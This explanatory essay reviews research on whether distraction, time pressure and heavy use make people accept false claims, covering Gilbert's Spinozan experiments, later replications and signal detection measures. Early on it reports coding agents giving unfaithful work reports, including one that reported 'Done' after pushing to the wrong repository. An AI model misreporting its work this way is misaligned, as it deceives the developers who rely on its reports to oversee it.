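# Do distraction and heavy use make people accept false claims from AI assistants?

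## What does it mean to accept a claim uncritically?

Accepting a claim uncritically means treating it as true without considering whether it is. Psychologists have run experiments on this for decades. It now matters to people who work with AI assistants and AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps and then report back or ask for approval), because they read many claims, some of them false, often while doing something else. Testing whether distraction and heavy use make them accept more false claims requires first deciding what counts as accepting one.

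A developer is in a meeting with her laptop open. A coding agent has finished a feature, and its report ends with "all tests pass". She reads the line, merges the change and goes back to listening.

She has some reason to be careful. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real developer sessions with the records of what the agents had done, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records could support, so some of these claims may have been true. They also studied a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged an agent and the agent had admitted the error. In one of those, the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed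 to the wrong repository, and the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed.

The tests in that case did pass. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that build software features in stages, shows the same gap between passing tests and working features. In 73.8% of the stages, the agent stopped with its own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages then passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. So "all tests pass" can be true and still carry almost no information about whether the feature works. The developer in the meeting read a claim that the tests passed, but acted on the claim that the feature worked. A researcher scoring her response has to choose which claim to score.

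### Believing, acting, relying and failing to check

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines believing something as regarding it as true. The developer may well believe that the feature works, or she may doubt it and merge the feature anyway because the release goes out at five and the change is easy to undo. *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) argues that practical pressure can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one setting that one would not accept in another. It distinguishes this attitude from belief and from mere supposition or pretence.

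For questions about distraction, a wider sense of "accept" is more useful than Bratman's. In this sense, a person accepts a claim if she treats it as true in her judgment or in her action. This includes both the developer who is convinced and the one who merges the code without being convinced. However, a log of merges and approvals shows only what a developer did. To learn what she believed, someone has to ask her, preferably when her answer has no consequences.

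Reliance is a policy towards a source, and a person can have it before seeing any particular claim. The developer may merge whatever this agent marks as finished because the last fifty changes were fine. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own. That probability can be high for good or bad reasons.

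Failing to check a claim is also different from accepting it. Someone who leaves a report unopened until the evening has neither checked it nor accepted it. People can also check a claim and still accept it when it is false. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians (more than a third of them final-year medical students) to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Over four blocks, the researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 90% to 0%. Half of the physicians had to give their own classification before they saw the AI's. The accuracy of these first answers did not decline significantly from block to block, but their final answers got worse, and only 52% were correct in the last block.

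These physicians had listened to the recording and formed a view, and many of them then switched from a correct view to a wrong one. The results from the last block are harder to interpret because the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture there. Even so, a definition of uncritical acceptance that covers only skipped checks would leave these people out. People can also keep following a system as they come to trust it less. The researchers measured trust separately, with a rating after every fifth recording, and it fell over the same blocks in which wrong advice was making the answers less accurate.

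### When following without checking makes sense

Checking takes time and attention, and most people don't have enough of either to check every sentence they read. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that whether it is worth monitoring other people's competence depends on how much effort the monitoring takes and how well it works. They compare ordinary trust to walking down a crowded street, where people monitor each other lightly and mostly unconsciously, then watch more closely when someone behaves oddly. On this view, trust and vigilance go together, and the concern is blind trust.

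Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses some simple assumptions to calculate how likely an error must be for checking to save time. Suppose a draft contains a serious error with probability q, and steady checking finds the error, if there is one, after five minutes on average. Fixing it takes ten minutes, while missing it takes up 600 minutes later, so finding it saves 590 minutes. The first minute of checking has roughly a q/5 chance of finding an error, so it saves about 118q minutes on average. That exceeds the minute spent only if q is above 1/118, or about 0.85%, so a source that errs less often than that is not worth checking.

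The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If a missed error wasted only 30 minutes, the same calculation would put the threshold at 25%, and a sensible person could accept without checking the work of a source that was wrong one time in five. These inputs are illustrative, and real checking does not proceed at a steady rate. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checking as taking more effort the deeper it goes. A quick look catches the obvious errors, but finding the rest requires recomputing the result or consulting an expert. A busy person therefore has another reason to stop checking early.

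Trusting a bad source is still a mistake. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks the error rate is a tenth of what it really is saves about 12 minutes of measured time per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted, provided that the source errs more than about 8.5% of the time. Skipping checks is justified only if the error rate is below 0.85%, and a worker who wants to be 95% confident of that needs 352 checked drafts in a row without an error.

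People can also accept too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people judged items such as skin lesions, deepfakes and hotel reviews with advice from an AI that was right 77% of the time. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, people switched to its answer in only 34% of cases. In the hotel-review data, the AI was right 87% of the time, while unaided people were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Those people would have done better by following more of the advice, even if they got no better at choosing which advice to follow.

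A rise in acceptance among busy people proves very little on its own, because someone who accepts more of everything may have reasonably decided to spend less time checking. A single mistake doesn't prove much either, since a claim that was 95% likely to be true is sometimes false. The usual standard is that people should accept an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues object on similar grounds that this standard mixes up what a person believes about the AI's general accuracy with how well she judges the case in front of her. To study the effect of distraction, we need to compare how acceptance of false claims changes with how acceptance of true ones changes.

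### Kinds of busyness

"Busy" covers several conditions that need not have the same effect.

Cognitive load is the demand that anything other than judging the claim places on attention or working memory. In a typical laboratory test, people hold a string of digits in mind while they read. Divided attention means doing or monitoring two or more tasks at once, or switching between them, as the developer in the meeting does. It usually increases cognitive load, but it also creates the risk that she looks away from the report and misses a line entirely.

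Time pressure limits how long a person has to judge a claim. Someone with thirty seconds and nothing else to do can give the claim her full attention, but she cannot open the test log and read it. Load has roughly the reverse effect, since a person under load has the time but too little capacity to use it.

Heavy use can mean reading many reports in one sitting or using an assistant heavily for months. Someone reading the fortieth report of an afternoon may have no second task or deadline and simply be tired of reading reports. Months of heavy use change what a person knows about the assistant, because she has seen how often it errs and perhaps where. That experience could make her better at spotting a bad report or make her less watchful, and an hour-long experiment cannot reproduce it.

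Some experiments combine time pressure with cognitive load, which makes it hard to tell which one affected people's judgments. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) describes one by Bago and colleagues in which people judged news headlines within seven seconds while doing a cognitive load task. They could then revise their answers without the deadline or the task. The revised answers were more accurate, mainly because people believed fewer of the false headlines.

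### Separating bias from poor discrimination

Every judgment of a claim as true or false falls into one of four cells.

| | She accepts it | She rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | Correct acceptance (a "hit") | Wrong rejection (a "miss") |
| The claim is false | Wrong acceptance (a "false alarm") | Correct rejection |

Two numbers summarise the table. H is the share of true claims she accepts, and F is the share of false claims she accepts. The table has no cell for "I'll look at it later", so a study has to decide in advance what to do with such answers.

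Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study how people tell faint signals from noise, turns H and F into two more informative numbers. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, apply it to news. Imagine that each claim lands somewhere on a scale of how true it seems to the reader. True claims land higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader accepts whatever lands above some cut-off. Discrimination, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two groups. Acceptance bias shows in the criterion c, which marks where the cut-off sits relative to the midpoint between them:

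d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(30%) is about −0.52. A d' of zero means she cannot tell true from false, and a negative c means she leans towards accepting. The formulas assume the two groups are equally spread out. They fail when someone accepts everything or nothing, because z is then infinite. Batailler and colleagues mention one fix, which is to replace a share of 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of claims behind it. A person who accepts ten true claims out of ten then gets an H of 95%.

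Now suppose that an undistracted person accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Distraction could change those shares in several ways.

| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistracted | 90% | 30% | 1.8 | −0.38 |
| Distracted: lower cut-off | 95% | 44% | 1.8 | −0.75 |
| Distracted: worse discrimination | 81% | 45% | 1.0 | −0.38 |
| Distracted: only false claims affected | 90% | 45% | 1.4 | −0.58 |

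Acceptance of false claims rises by about the same amount in all three distracted cases, so researchers could not distinguish them by planting only false claims and counting how many were accepted. With the lower cut-off, she still tells true claims from false ones as well as before, but is more willing to accept any claim. With worse discrimination, she is no more willing to accept claims overall, but true and false ones look more alike to her, so she also rejects more true ones.

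The difference shows in the total number of mistakes. If 5 in every 100 claims are false, the undistracted person makes about 11 mistakes per 100 claims, nearly all of them rejections of true claims. The person with the lower cut-off makes only about 7, although she accepts 2.2 false claims instead of 1.5. The person with worse discrimination makes about 20. Whether the lower cut-off is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to reject a true claim, as in Lijo's example.

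The last row shows the pattern we would expect if the Spinozan account is right. On this account, understanding a statement includes believing it, and rejecting it is a later step that takes effort. Distraction would then interfere with rejecting false claims but not with accepting true ones. Both d' and c would change, so neither identifies the pattern by itself, and a study has to report H and F as well.

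Experiments can distinguish at least some of these patterns. Sultan and colleagues had 760 people judge true and false headlines, with a six-second limit for about half the participants. The limit lowered discrimination from 1.44 to 1.17 but produced no credible change in bias, and both groups leaned towards calling headlines false. (Their bias measure has the opposite sign to c, so a negative value means a leaning towards "false".) Accuracy fell for both true and false headlines, so the result is closest to the row for worse discrimination. The experiment tested a deadline without a second task, so it doesn't show what effect a second task would have.

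## Does understanding a statement start with believing it?

The idea that rejecting a claim takes more effort than accepting it goes back to a disagreement between Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought that people can understand a statement first and then decide whether to believe it. Spinoza thought that people believe whatever they understand, if only for a moment, and can reject it only afterwards. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his co-workers tested the two views in experiments published in 1990 and 1993.

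### The two accounts

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the mind to a library in which nearly all the books are nonfiction. The librarian could put a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on every other book, so anyone could tell that an untagged book had not been read yet. Or she could tag only the novels, which is much less work, but then a new novel looks like nonfiction until she reads it.

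On the Cartesian account, someone who reads a statement first represents it in her mind without judging it true or false. She then assesses it and either accepts or rejects it. Accepting and rejecting are two possible results of the same step, so anything that disrupts the step should affect both.

On the Spinozan account, a person represents a statement as true as soon as she understands it. If she then assesses it and finds it true, she has nothing more to do. If she finds it false, she has to mark it as false, which takes more time and attention.

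On the Spinozan account, the initial belief may last only an instant, so the account doesn't imply that people go on believing everything they read. *Thinking is Believing* (Mandelbaum, 2013) defends a strong version, in which belief comes in degrees and merely entertaining a proposition makes a person confident enough in it to affect what she does. Mandelbaum also notes that some historians think Descartes did not hold the Cartesian view, so "Spinozan" and "Cartesian" are best taken as labels for theories.

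Gilbert and colleagues give some reasons, apart from experiments, to take the Spinozan account seriously. If most of what people hear is true, it takes less effort to mark only the false statements. Perception also seems to work this way. A driver who sees a dog lying in the road swerves first and wonders later whether it was really a dog. Language comprehension may have inherited this process from perception. Most people feel that they can consider a claim without believing it, but Gilbert and colleagues reply that this feeling may be an illusion, and introspection can't settle the question.

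Both accounts predict that people with plenty of time end up with each statement correctly marked as true or false, so watching such people doesn't settle the question either. The accounts differ over what happens when a person is interrupted partway.

| | Cartesian account | Spinozan account |
|---|---|---|
| True statement, assessment interrupted | No verdict | Held as true |
| False statement, assessment interrupted | No verdict | Still held as true |

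If the Cartesian account is right, people who are interrupted should later say they don't know whether a statement was true, or guess and make mistakes in both directions. If the Spinozan account is right, they should mistake false statements for true ones, but not the reverse. An experiment needs answers about both true and false statements, since interruption might simply make people more likely to say "true".

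### Interrupting people as they learn invented words

Gilbert and colleagues told 35 women at the University of Texas that they would learn Hopi vocabulary, but the words were nonsense. A computer showed 28 definitions, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", for eight seconds each. On most trials, after a pause, the word "true" or "false" appeared for three seconds to tell the participant whether the definition was correct. On the other trials, no label appeared.

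The analysis used twelve of the labelled definitions, six true and six false. On four of them (two true, two false), a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after the label appeared, and the participant had to press a button as fast as she could. At the end, the computer asked about each definition ("Is a twyrin a doctor?"), and she could answer "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

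The researchers dropped two women who had missed some of the tones. The other 33 answered as follows. The last column is the remainder after the "true" and "false" answers.

| | Answered "true" | Answered "false" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| True definition, no tone | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| True definition, tone | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| False definition, no tone | 21% | 55% | 24% |
| False definition, tone | 33% | 35% | 32% |

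The tone had almost no effect on answers about the true definitions. For the false ones, it cut correct answers from 55% to 35% and raised the share that participants called true from 21% to 33%. The Spinozan account predicts this pattern, which resembles the case from the previous section in which distraction affects only false claims. The fit is imperfect, because only 12 points of the 20-point drop in correct answers became "true" answers. The other 8 became neither "true" nor "false", and the Cartesian account predicts that interrupted readers will reach no verdict.

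Each woman saw only two false definitions with a tone, so the group gave about 66 answers to them, and the rise from 21% to 33% amounts to about eight answers. If the tone had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time (p = .067), which is above the usual 5% threshold. There is stronger evidence that the tone reduced correct answers more for false definitions than for true ones (p = .028).

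The interruption was also very slight. Participants pressed the button a little over half a second after the tone began, and the label stayed on the screen for more than a second after that. If such a small interruption can stop someone from marking a statement as false, that step must be easy to disrupt. Participants took slightly longer to press the button after a false label (577 milliseconds) than after a true one (537), as expected if false labels gave them more to do, but this difference also just missed the 5% threshold.

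Several checks by Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the tone did not simply make people forget and then guess "true". Participants were about as likely to say they had never seen a definition whether or not a tone had interrupted it (9% with a tone, 8% without). The test also included nine new definitions, and when participants wrongly claimed to remember one of these, they called it false more often than true (8% against 3%). Participants who called a false definition true also took no longer when there had been a tone, although guessing might be expected to slow them down.

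These checks are good evidence against the idea that people forgot the definitions entirely, but weaker evidence against the idea that they remembered a definition and forgot its label. A definition someone has never seen feels unfamiliar, which is a reason to call it false, but a half-remembered one may feel familiar enough to call true. The response times are relevant to this possibility only if guessing is slow.

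### Does it help to know in advance?

People may start from "true" because most of what they hear is true. If so, they should be able to start from "false" when they have reason to. Gilbert and colleagues tested this with 20 women, two of whom they later excluded. The women watched short videos of 16 men smiling and learned whether each man was really happy or pretending. They learned this before seeing the face on some trials and afterward on others. On some trials a tone followed, and the women had to press one button for a high tone and another for a low one.

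The tone again reduced accuracy only for the false smiles, which participants correctly identified 65% of the time without a tone and 35% with one. For the genuine smiles, the figures were 60% and 65%. Whether the label came before or after the face made no detectable difference. Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that people cannot choose to represent something as false from the start, even when they know beforehand that it is false.

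The experiment collected too little data to support that conclusion. Each participant saw only one interrupted false smile with the label first and one with the label second, so the comparison rests on 18 answers of each kind. A warning could have helped considerably without the experiment detecting it. The test also offered only "true" and "false" as answers, so a participant who had no idea had to guess. Gilbert and colleagues considered whether the smiles might have looked so sincere that people guessed "true", and had two judges rate them. The average rating was 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 9, close to the neutral midpoint of 5.

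### Prison sentences

Misremembering a label doesn't necessarily mean believing a falsehood, so Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, looked at what people did with the false information. *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) describes their first experiment. Participants played a trial judge and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other less serious. Half of the participants had to search for digits while they read the false statements.

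The essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* adds that the digits crawled past all participants, but only the busy group had to look for fives. It reports that participants who were not busy recommended average prison terms of 6.03 years when the false details excused the crime and 7.03 years when they made it worse, a gap of one year. For busy participants, the corresponding averages were 5.83 years and nearly twice that, a gap of roughly five years.

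Almost all of that increase comes from the aggravating details. If busy readers had also believed the false excuses, they should have been more lenient than the other readers, but the sentences they recommended were only about two months shorter (5.83 years against 6.03). The excuses may have been weak, or sentences may have had little room to fall. Either way, the averages are much better evidence that busy readers used false accusations than that they used every kind of false information.

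Pantazi and colleagues put the overall effect at f = 0.68, where 0.4 is conventionally considered large. They report n = 35 for the comparison but don't make clear whether that is one group or the whole sample. In their own versions of the experiment, load made no difference.

Participants also took a memory test. The busy group remembered more of the false statements as true, and did no worse than the others on the true statements. This is weaker evidence of an asymmetry than the similar result in the vocabulary experiment, because the busy group searched for digits only during the false statements. Both groups read the true statements without distraction, so there was little reason for their memory of those to differ.

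The second experiment again gave people false information about a criminal defendant and put some of them under load. The third used time pressure instead of load. Participants read false information about a college student, some of them in a hurry, and then judged how much they liked the student. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone report that load and time pressure both led people to believe the false information and use it in their decisions. The Spinozan account predicts this, since a reader who fails to mark a statement as false should go on believing it, whether she lacked attention or time.

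### Why a sentence might reveal a belief

The vocabulary experiment tested participants on the labels themselves. A participant who didn't remember a label still had to answer, and her "true" might have been a guess that she would never have acted on. A judge deciding on a prison term, by contrast, has no reason to add years because of a detail in the report that she thinks is false or has no view about. If the detail leads her to give a longer term, she seems to be treating it as true. This is acceptance in the sense used here, though Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone went further and called it belief.

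The length of a prison sentence may not show what the person who chose it believed. A story can affect people's view of someone even when they know it is false. A judge who reads a vivid and cruel detail may be angry at the defendant even if she could immediately say that the detail was in red. Load might make it harder for her to set that anger aside without changing what she believes. The one-year gap among participants who were not busy could be a small effect of this kind.

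The memory test helps a little here, because busy participants called more of the false statements true. But it also brings back the problem that the prison sentences were supposed to solve. A judge who has forgotten that a detail was in red will use it in good faith, because most of the report is true. She then believes the detail when she passes sentence, but she may not have believed it when she first understood it. The Spinozan account is a claim about that first moment, and all these experiments measured people's answers afterwards.

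### Losing a label and missing a falsehood

In the invented-word, smiling-face and crime-report experiments, the researchers told participants which items were false, so participants didn't have to work it out themselves. Gilbert and colleagues chose nonsense words such as "twyrin" so that participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge instead of the label. The experiments showed that an interruption or a second task can keep people from using a label they have just seen.

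Someone who reads a false claim in ordinary work usually has no such label. She has to notice that something is wrong, perhaps look for evidence, and only then reject the claim. Suppose the developer reads "all tests pass" during her meeting, but the feature is broken. She could give the report her full attention and still not find out, because the evidence isn't in the report. In that case, distraction wouldn't be the reason she believed the feature worked.

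This makes it hard to say how much distraction affects the acceptance of unlabelled claims. The effect could be smaller than in the experiments, because undistracted readers also accept many false claims, which leaves fewer rejections for distraction to disrupt. It could also be larger, because detecting a falsehood takes more work than reading a coloured word. The 1990 and 1993 results apply most directly when the developer has already learned whether a claim is true. For example, a colleague might tell her that a figure in the agent's report is wrong, and an hour later, while busy with something else, she might copy that figure into an email.

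One experiment from 1990 did ask people to detect falsehoods for themselves. Gilbert and colleagues taught 30 students 20 facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, showing each fact three times. The students then saw new sentences about glarks, some of them false, and either judged whether a sentence was true or just read it as fast as they could. About ten seconds later, they saw some of the sentences they had only read again and had to judge whether they were true.

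Reading a sentence first made students more likely to call it true. They correctly accepted 95.9% of the true sentences they had already speed-read, compared with 91.6% of those they hadn't seen. They correctly rejected 75.5% of the false sentences they had speed-read, compared with 83.1% of those they hadn't seen. Gilbert and colleagues had predicted both differences because they thought speed-reading leaves behind a record of the sentence as true, which helps students judge true sentences but misleads them about false ones. They also found that students did better on a false sentence if they had judged it the first time instead of only reading it, so seeing a falsehood twice was not enough to cause the errors. But those students could have repeated the answer they had given ten seconds before.

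These averages imply that the students' ability to tell true sentences from false ones hardly changed (d' went from 2.3 to 2.4), but they became more inclined to say "true" to anything they had just read (c fell from −0.21 to −0.52). The students had to detect falsehoods themselves, but they had no second task to distract them. In the 1990 experiments that did distract people, participants had already been told what was false.

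## Did the finding survive later tests?

Later studies confirm part of what Gilbert and his co-workers found but cast doubt on the explanation. People do misremember false statements as true, often more than they misremember true statements as false. But they also do this when nothing distracts them, and some of their mistakes look like guesses.

Researchers still rely on the original account, including in work on AI. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) present it as key to understanding how people judge claims online. They suggest that cognitive load, stress or time pressure may keep readers from questioning claims they have automatically accepted. Their experiment, with 405 people, compared chatbot conversations with articles and forum posts but did not vary cognitive load.

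No one appears to have published a direct repetition of the 1990 or 1993 experiments that used the original materials, procedure and questions and had a plan registered in advance. This gap matters because the invented-word result rests on so few answers, and a direct repetition would test whether it was a fluke. Most later researchers changed either the statements people read or the answers they could give.

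### The crime reports again

The closest repetition is an experiment by Pantazi and colleagues, who obtained the 1993 crime reports from Gilbert's group and adapted them into French. Students read the reports aloud as the text moved across a screen, with true statements in green (black in the original) and false ones in red. During the false statements, students in the busy group also saw sets of six digits and had to press one key if a set contained a five and another if it didn't. The analysis covered 43 students, 23 of them in the busy group.

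Both groups judged a criminal much more harshly when the false statements made his crime look worse. The gap between the two versions was 1.35 standard deviations among busy students and 1.00 among the others. The difference between the groups is in the direction Gilbert predicted, but chance could easily have produced it.

The researchers calculated that 12 participants would give them a 95% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original. Forty-three should therefore have been plenty to find an effect of that size, but a study with that many participants could easily have missed a modest one. It is also unclear how much load the digit task put on students. Busy students responded correctly to only 18% of the digit groups, although guessing would have got about half of them right, so they presumably left many unanswered. They were certainly under load if reading aloud took up all their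 attention, but under less load than the researchers intended if they gave up on the digits. The task did have some effect, because busy students remembered fewer of the colours correctly.

Pantazi and colleagues also ran an audio version with 74 students. One speaker read the true statements and another read the false ones. The busy half of the students counted forms of the French verb *avoir* ("to have"). They reported about 29 of the 42 on average, so they were clearly doing the task. False statements again swayed both groups, and by similar amounts (0.48 standard deviations for busy students, 0.57 for the others).

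Students did the counting task during both true and false statements, which fixed a weakness of the 1993 design. The distraction damaged memory for both kinds of statement. Distracted students mistook more false statements for true ones and more true statements for false ones. There were signs of this in the 1993 results. According to Pantazi and colleagues, distraction in the second 1993 experiment also made people more likely to think that statements were new, whether they were true or false.

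Both groups misremembered false statements as true more often than the reverse. Pantazi and colleagues conclude that this bias doesn't depend on distraction and probably arises after people have understood a statement, when they remember what it said but forget whether it was labeled true or false. They also considered whether students had learned to expect "true" because the reports contained more true statements than false ones. The bias remained in a third experiment, which used equal numbers of true and false statements and no distraction.

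The finding largely disappeared when the researchers broke up the story. In a fourth experiment, 43 students read a short summary of each crime and then separate statements, each with the word "true" or "false" underneath. Overall, these students mistook false statements for true ones no more often than the reverse. Undistracted women in the invented-word experiment, who also read separate statements, made the two mistakes about equally often too (21% and 22%). A detail in a story fits with the details around it, which may make it seem true or make it harder to remember whether it was labeled true or false. But this comparison is between different experiments, and the students in the third one listened instead of reading, so the story format may not be the only cause.

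Defenders of the Spinozan account still use the crime reports. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, argue that false details accepted under load serve as premises in people's reasoning, as beliefs do. They say that the false excuses shortened the sentences and the false accusations lengthened them, although in 1993 the excuses made very little difference. The French results support the claim that false details affect people's judgments, but the effect was about as large when people had attention to spare.

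### Statements that readers can check against what they know

Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, point out that all of Gilbert's materials covered subjects nobody has beliefs about, such as twyrins, so participants had nothing to compare the statements with. In ordinary life, people usually know something about the subject and might use that knowledge to reject a false claim early on.

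Even labeled falsehoods differ in how much they tell us. Learning that a man doesn't own a phone tells us something unusual about him, while learning that he hasn't climbed Everest tells us almost nothing. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) tested both kinds of statement and found that an interruption damaged people's memory for falsity only when the falsity was uninformative. "A twyrin is not a doctor" is very uninformative, so Gilbert may have picked the type of statement most likely to produce his result. A Spinozan could reply that an informative falsehood is easier to mark as false because the reader has something to put in its place. Even if that is right, distraction has much less effect on rejection than the original experiments suggested.

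*The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019) repeated the invented-word experiment with plausible and implausible statements about the real world. When the statements were plausible, people mistook false for true more often than true for false, as in 1990, but when they were implausible, people more often mistook true for false.

That reversal poses a problem for Mandelbaum, who argues that background beliefs have no influence on what a person initially believes. On his account, people should at first believe an implausible statement as easily as a plausible one. He could reply that they then reject the implausible ones so fast that an interruption comes too late. Another possibility would weaken the evidence for both sides. Someone who has forgotten a statement's label may find the statement absurd during the test and answer "false". Her answer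 would then reflect what she thinks during the test, and would be weak evidence of what she thought when she first read the statement.

Richter and colleagues got closer to that first moment with a task in which the truth of a sentence doesn't matter. A sentence appears one word at a time, and at some point the participant has to say whether the word just shown is spelled correctly. If the sentence is "Ice is hot", the correct answer is "yes", because "hot" is spelled correctly. Yet people are slower to say "yes" after a false sentence than after a true one, and a true sentence interferes with saying "no". Richter and colleagues call this the epistemic Stroop effect, after the task in which people struggle to name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. Isberner and Richter found similar interference from implausible words, even when people only had to judge a word's colour.

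So readers quickly notice that a sentence is false, even when they haven't been asked to and noticing interferes with their task. They could still have believed "Ice is hot" for a fraction of a second and rejected it before pressing the key, and no measurement of the key press can rule that out.

The effect of mental load is easier to test. Mandelbaum holds that the more mentally taxed people are, the harder it is for them to reject a claim. Porot and Mandelbaum make the stronger claim that people under load cannot engage the system that rejects claims. In their first two experiments, Richter and colleagues found that people with relevant beliefs rejected false assertions efficiently, even while doing a second task. If that is right, the stronger claim is false, at least for statements that conflict with something the reader knows.

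Some philosophers and psychologists would expect this result because they think people evolved to be vigilant about what others tell them, and that the mind efficiently checks new claims against existing beliefs. Porot and Mandelbaum reply that this checking is a separate, effortful process that often doesn't start. They acknowledge in a footnote that people in a sceptical frame of mind seem able to reject information quickly, so the two sides disagree mainly about how often quick rejection happens, and less about whether it is possible.

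Quick rejection also has a serious limit, because it compares a claim with the reader's beliefs, which may be wrong. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, gave people true and false claims about scientific controversies such as biofuels. In the spelling task, which they ran with 84 people and repeated with 226, false claims that went against the reader's position slowed "yes" answers, but false claims that fitted it caused no significant delay compared with true ones.

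Knowledge may not help much if readers have to search their memory for it. Pantazi and colleagues describe an experiment by Fiedler and co-workers in which people saw the inside of a flat and then read true and false statements about it. Later, they remembered seeing things that only the false statements had mentioned, and distraction made no difference. They had seen the flat themselves, but apparently didn't remember it clearly enough to reject the false statements.

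A developer who reads "all tests pass" is poorly placed to notice if the claim is false, because she expects the tests to pass and hasn't seen the test log.

### When people may say they are unsure

A person who has forgotten a label and has to answer "true" or "false" will guess, and may have good reason to guess "true". Street and Richardson (2015) tested what happens when people don't have to guess. Their participants judged whether speakers were lying, pressing a button from the moment the speaker appeared and switching whenever they changed their minds. With only two buttons, they leaned towards "truth" in the first moments, as the Spinozan account predicts. When they could also choose "unsure", this early leaning disappeared.

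Those participants had no second task, so a defender could argue that their ability to reject claims had affected even their earliest answers. In *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes* (2016), Street and Kingstone therefore returned to Gilbert's method. Students watched silent eight-second videos of people talking. After each one, the word "Truth" or "Lie" appeared, and on some trials the students had to respond to a tone, with the same timing as in the invented-word experiment. Later, they saw a still picture of each speaker and had to recall the label. Forty-two students could answer only "truth" or "lie", while another 39 could also say they were unsure.

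Gilbert's effect returned in the group that had to choose. These students leaned towards "truth" when a tone had interrupted the speaker's label, but not otherwise. This deserves some weight as a successful repetition because the materials were new and the interruption was again very slight. In the group with the extra option, the tone did not increase the share of "truth" answers.

Street and Kingstone calculated that share without the "unsure" answers, which made up 10% of responses. That can be enough to remove a small bias. Suppose that 55 of 100 people would answer "truth" and 45 "lie". If ten of the 55 switch to "unsure", the remaining answers split evenly, 45 to 45. The effect can therefore come from a fairly small number of people who don't know and answer "truth" only when they can't answer "unsure".

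Street and Kingstone's explanation, the informed Cartesian account, is that an interruption leaves people undecided, and if they have to answer, they use what they know about the situation. Most people tell the truth most of the time, so "truth" is a sensible guess. If they are right, the bias should reverse where lies are common. Street and Kingstone point out that police officers tend to judge suspects' statements to be lies, and that people who expect most speakers to lie lean towards disbelief from the start. The 1990 experiment with smiling faces had suggested, on very little data, that knowing in advance doesn't help.

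Guessing explains the smiling-face result most easily, because participants had only two possible answers. In the invented-word experiment, participants could also answer "no information", and the tone still raised the share of false definitions they called true. But "no information" was meant for definitions shown without a label. A participant who remembered seeing a label but not which one had no accurate answer, so she may have guessed too.

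Mandelbaum's version of the Spinozan account offers a way to explain these results. On his view, belief comes in degrees and need not be conscious, so someone could sincerely press "unsure" while believing the claim strongly enough for it to affect her behavior.

This may be true, but if "unsure" doesn't count as evidence that a person lacks a belief, then "true" from someone who had to choose isn't good evidence that she has one. The Spinozan account would lose most of its support from the 1990 experiments, which consists of such forced answers. It would have to rely on what people do with false information, as in the prison sentences, and Pantazi and colleagues found no effect of load there.

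### Separating memory for a label from guessing

An "unsure" button reduces guessing, but some people will guess anyway. Psychologists can instead allow guessing and estimate how often it happens, using multinomial processing tree models. Such a model lists the steps that could lead to each answer and gives each step a probability. A computer then finds the probabilities that best reproduce how often people gave each answer.

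Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used a model of this type. In their memory test, a participant sees a claim and says whether it is old or new. If she says "old", she also says whether it came with a "true" label, a "false" label or no label. The model assumes that she recognises an old claim with probability D and, if she does, remembers its label with probability d. If she has forgotten the label, she guesses whether there was one and, if so, which. If she doesn't recognise the claim, she guesses whether it is old and then guesses the label in the same way.

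The model can separate memory from guessing because it assumes that people guess in the same way about every kind of claim. Someone who has forgotten a label can't guess "true" more often for the claims that really had a "true" label. Leaving out claims that she doesn't recognise, and writing g for the probability that she guesses "true", we get:

true claims that she calls true = d + (1 − d)g

false claims that she calls true = (1 − d)g

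Now suppose she guesses "true" 70% of the time and "false" otherwise, and distraction lowers her memory for both kinds of label from 50% to 30%.

| | Labels remembered | True claims called true | False claims called true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistracted | 50% | 85% | 35% |
| Distracted | 30% | 79% | 49% |

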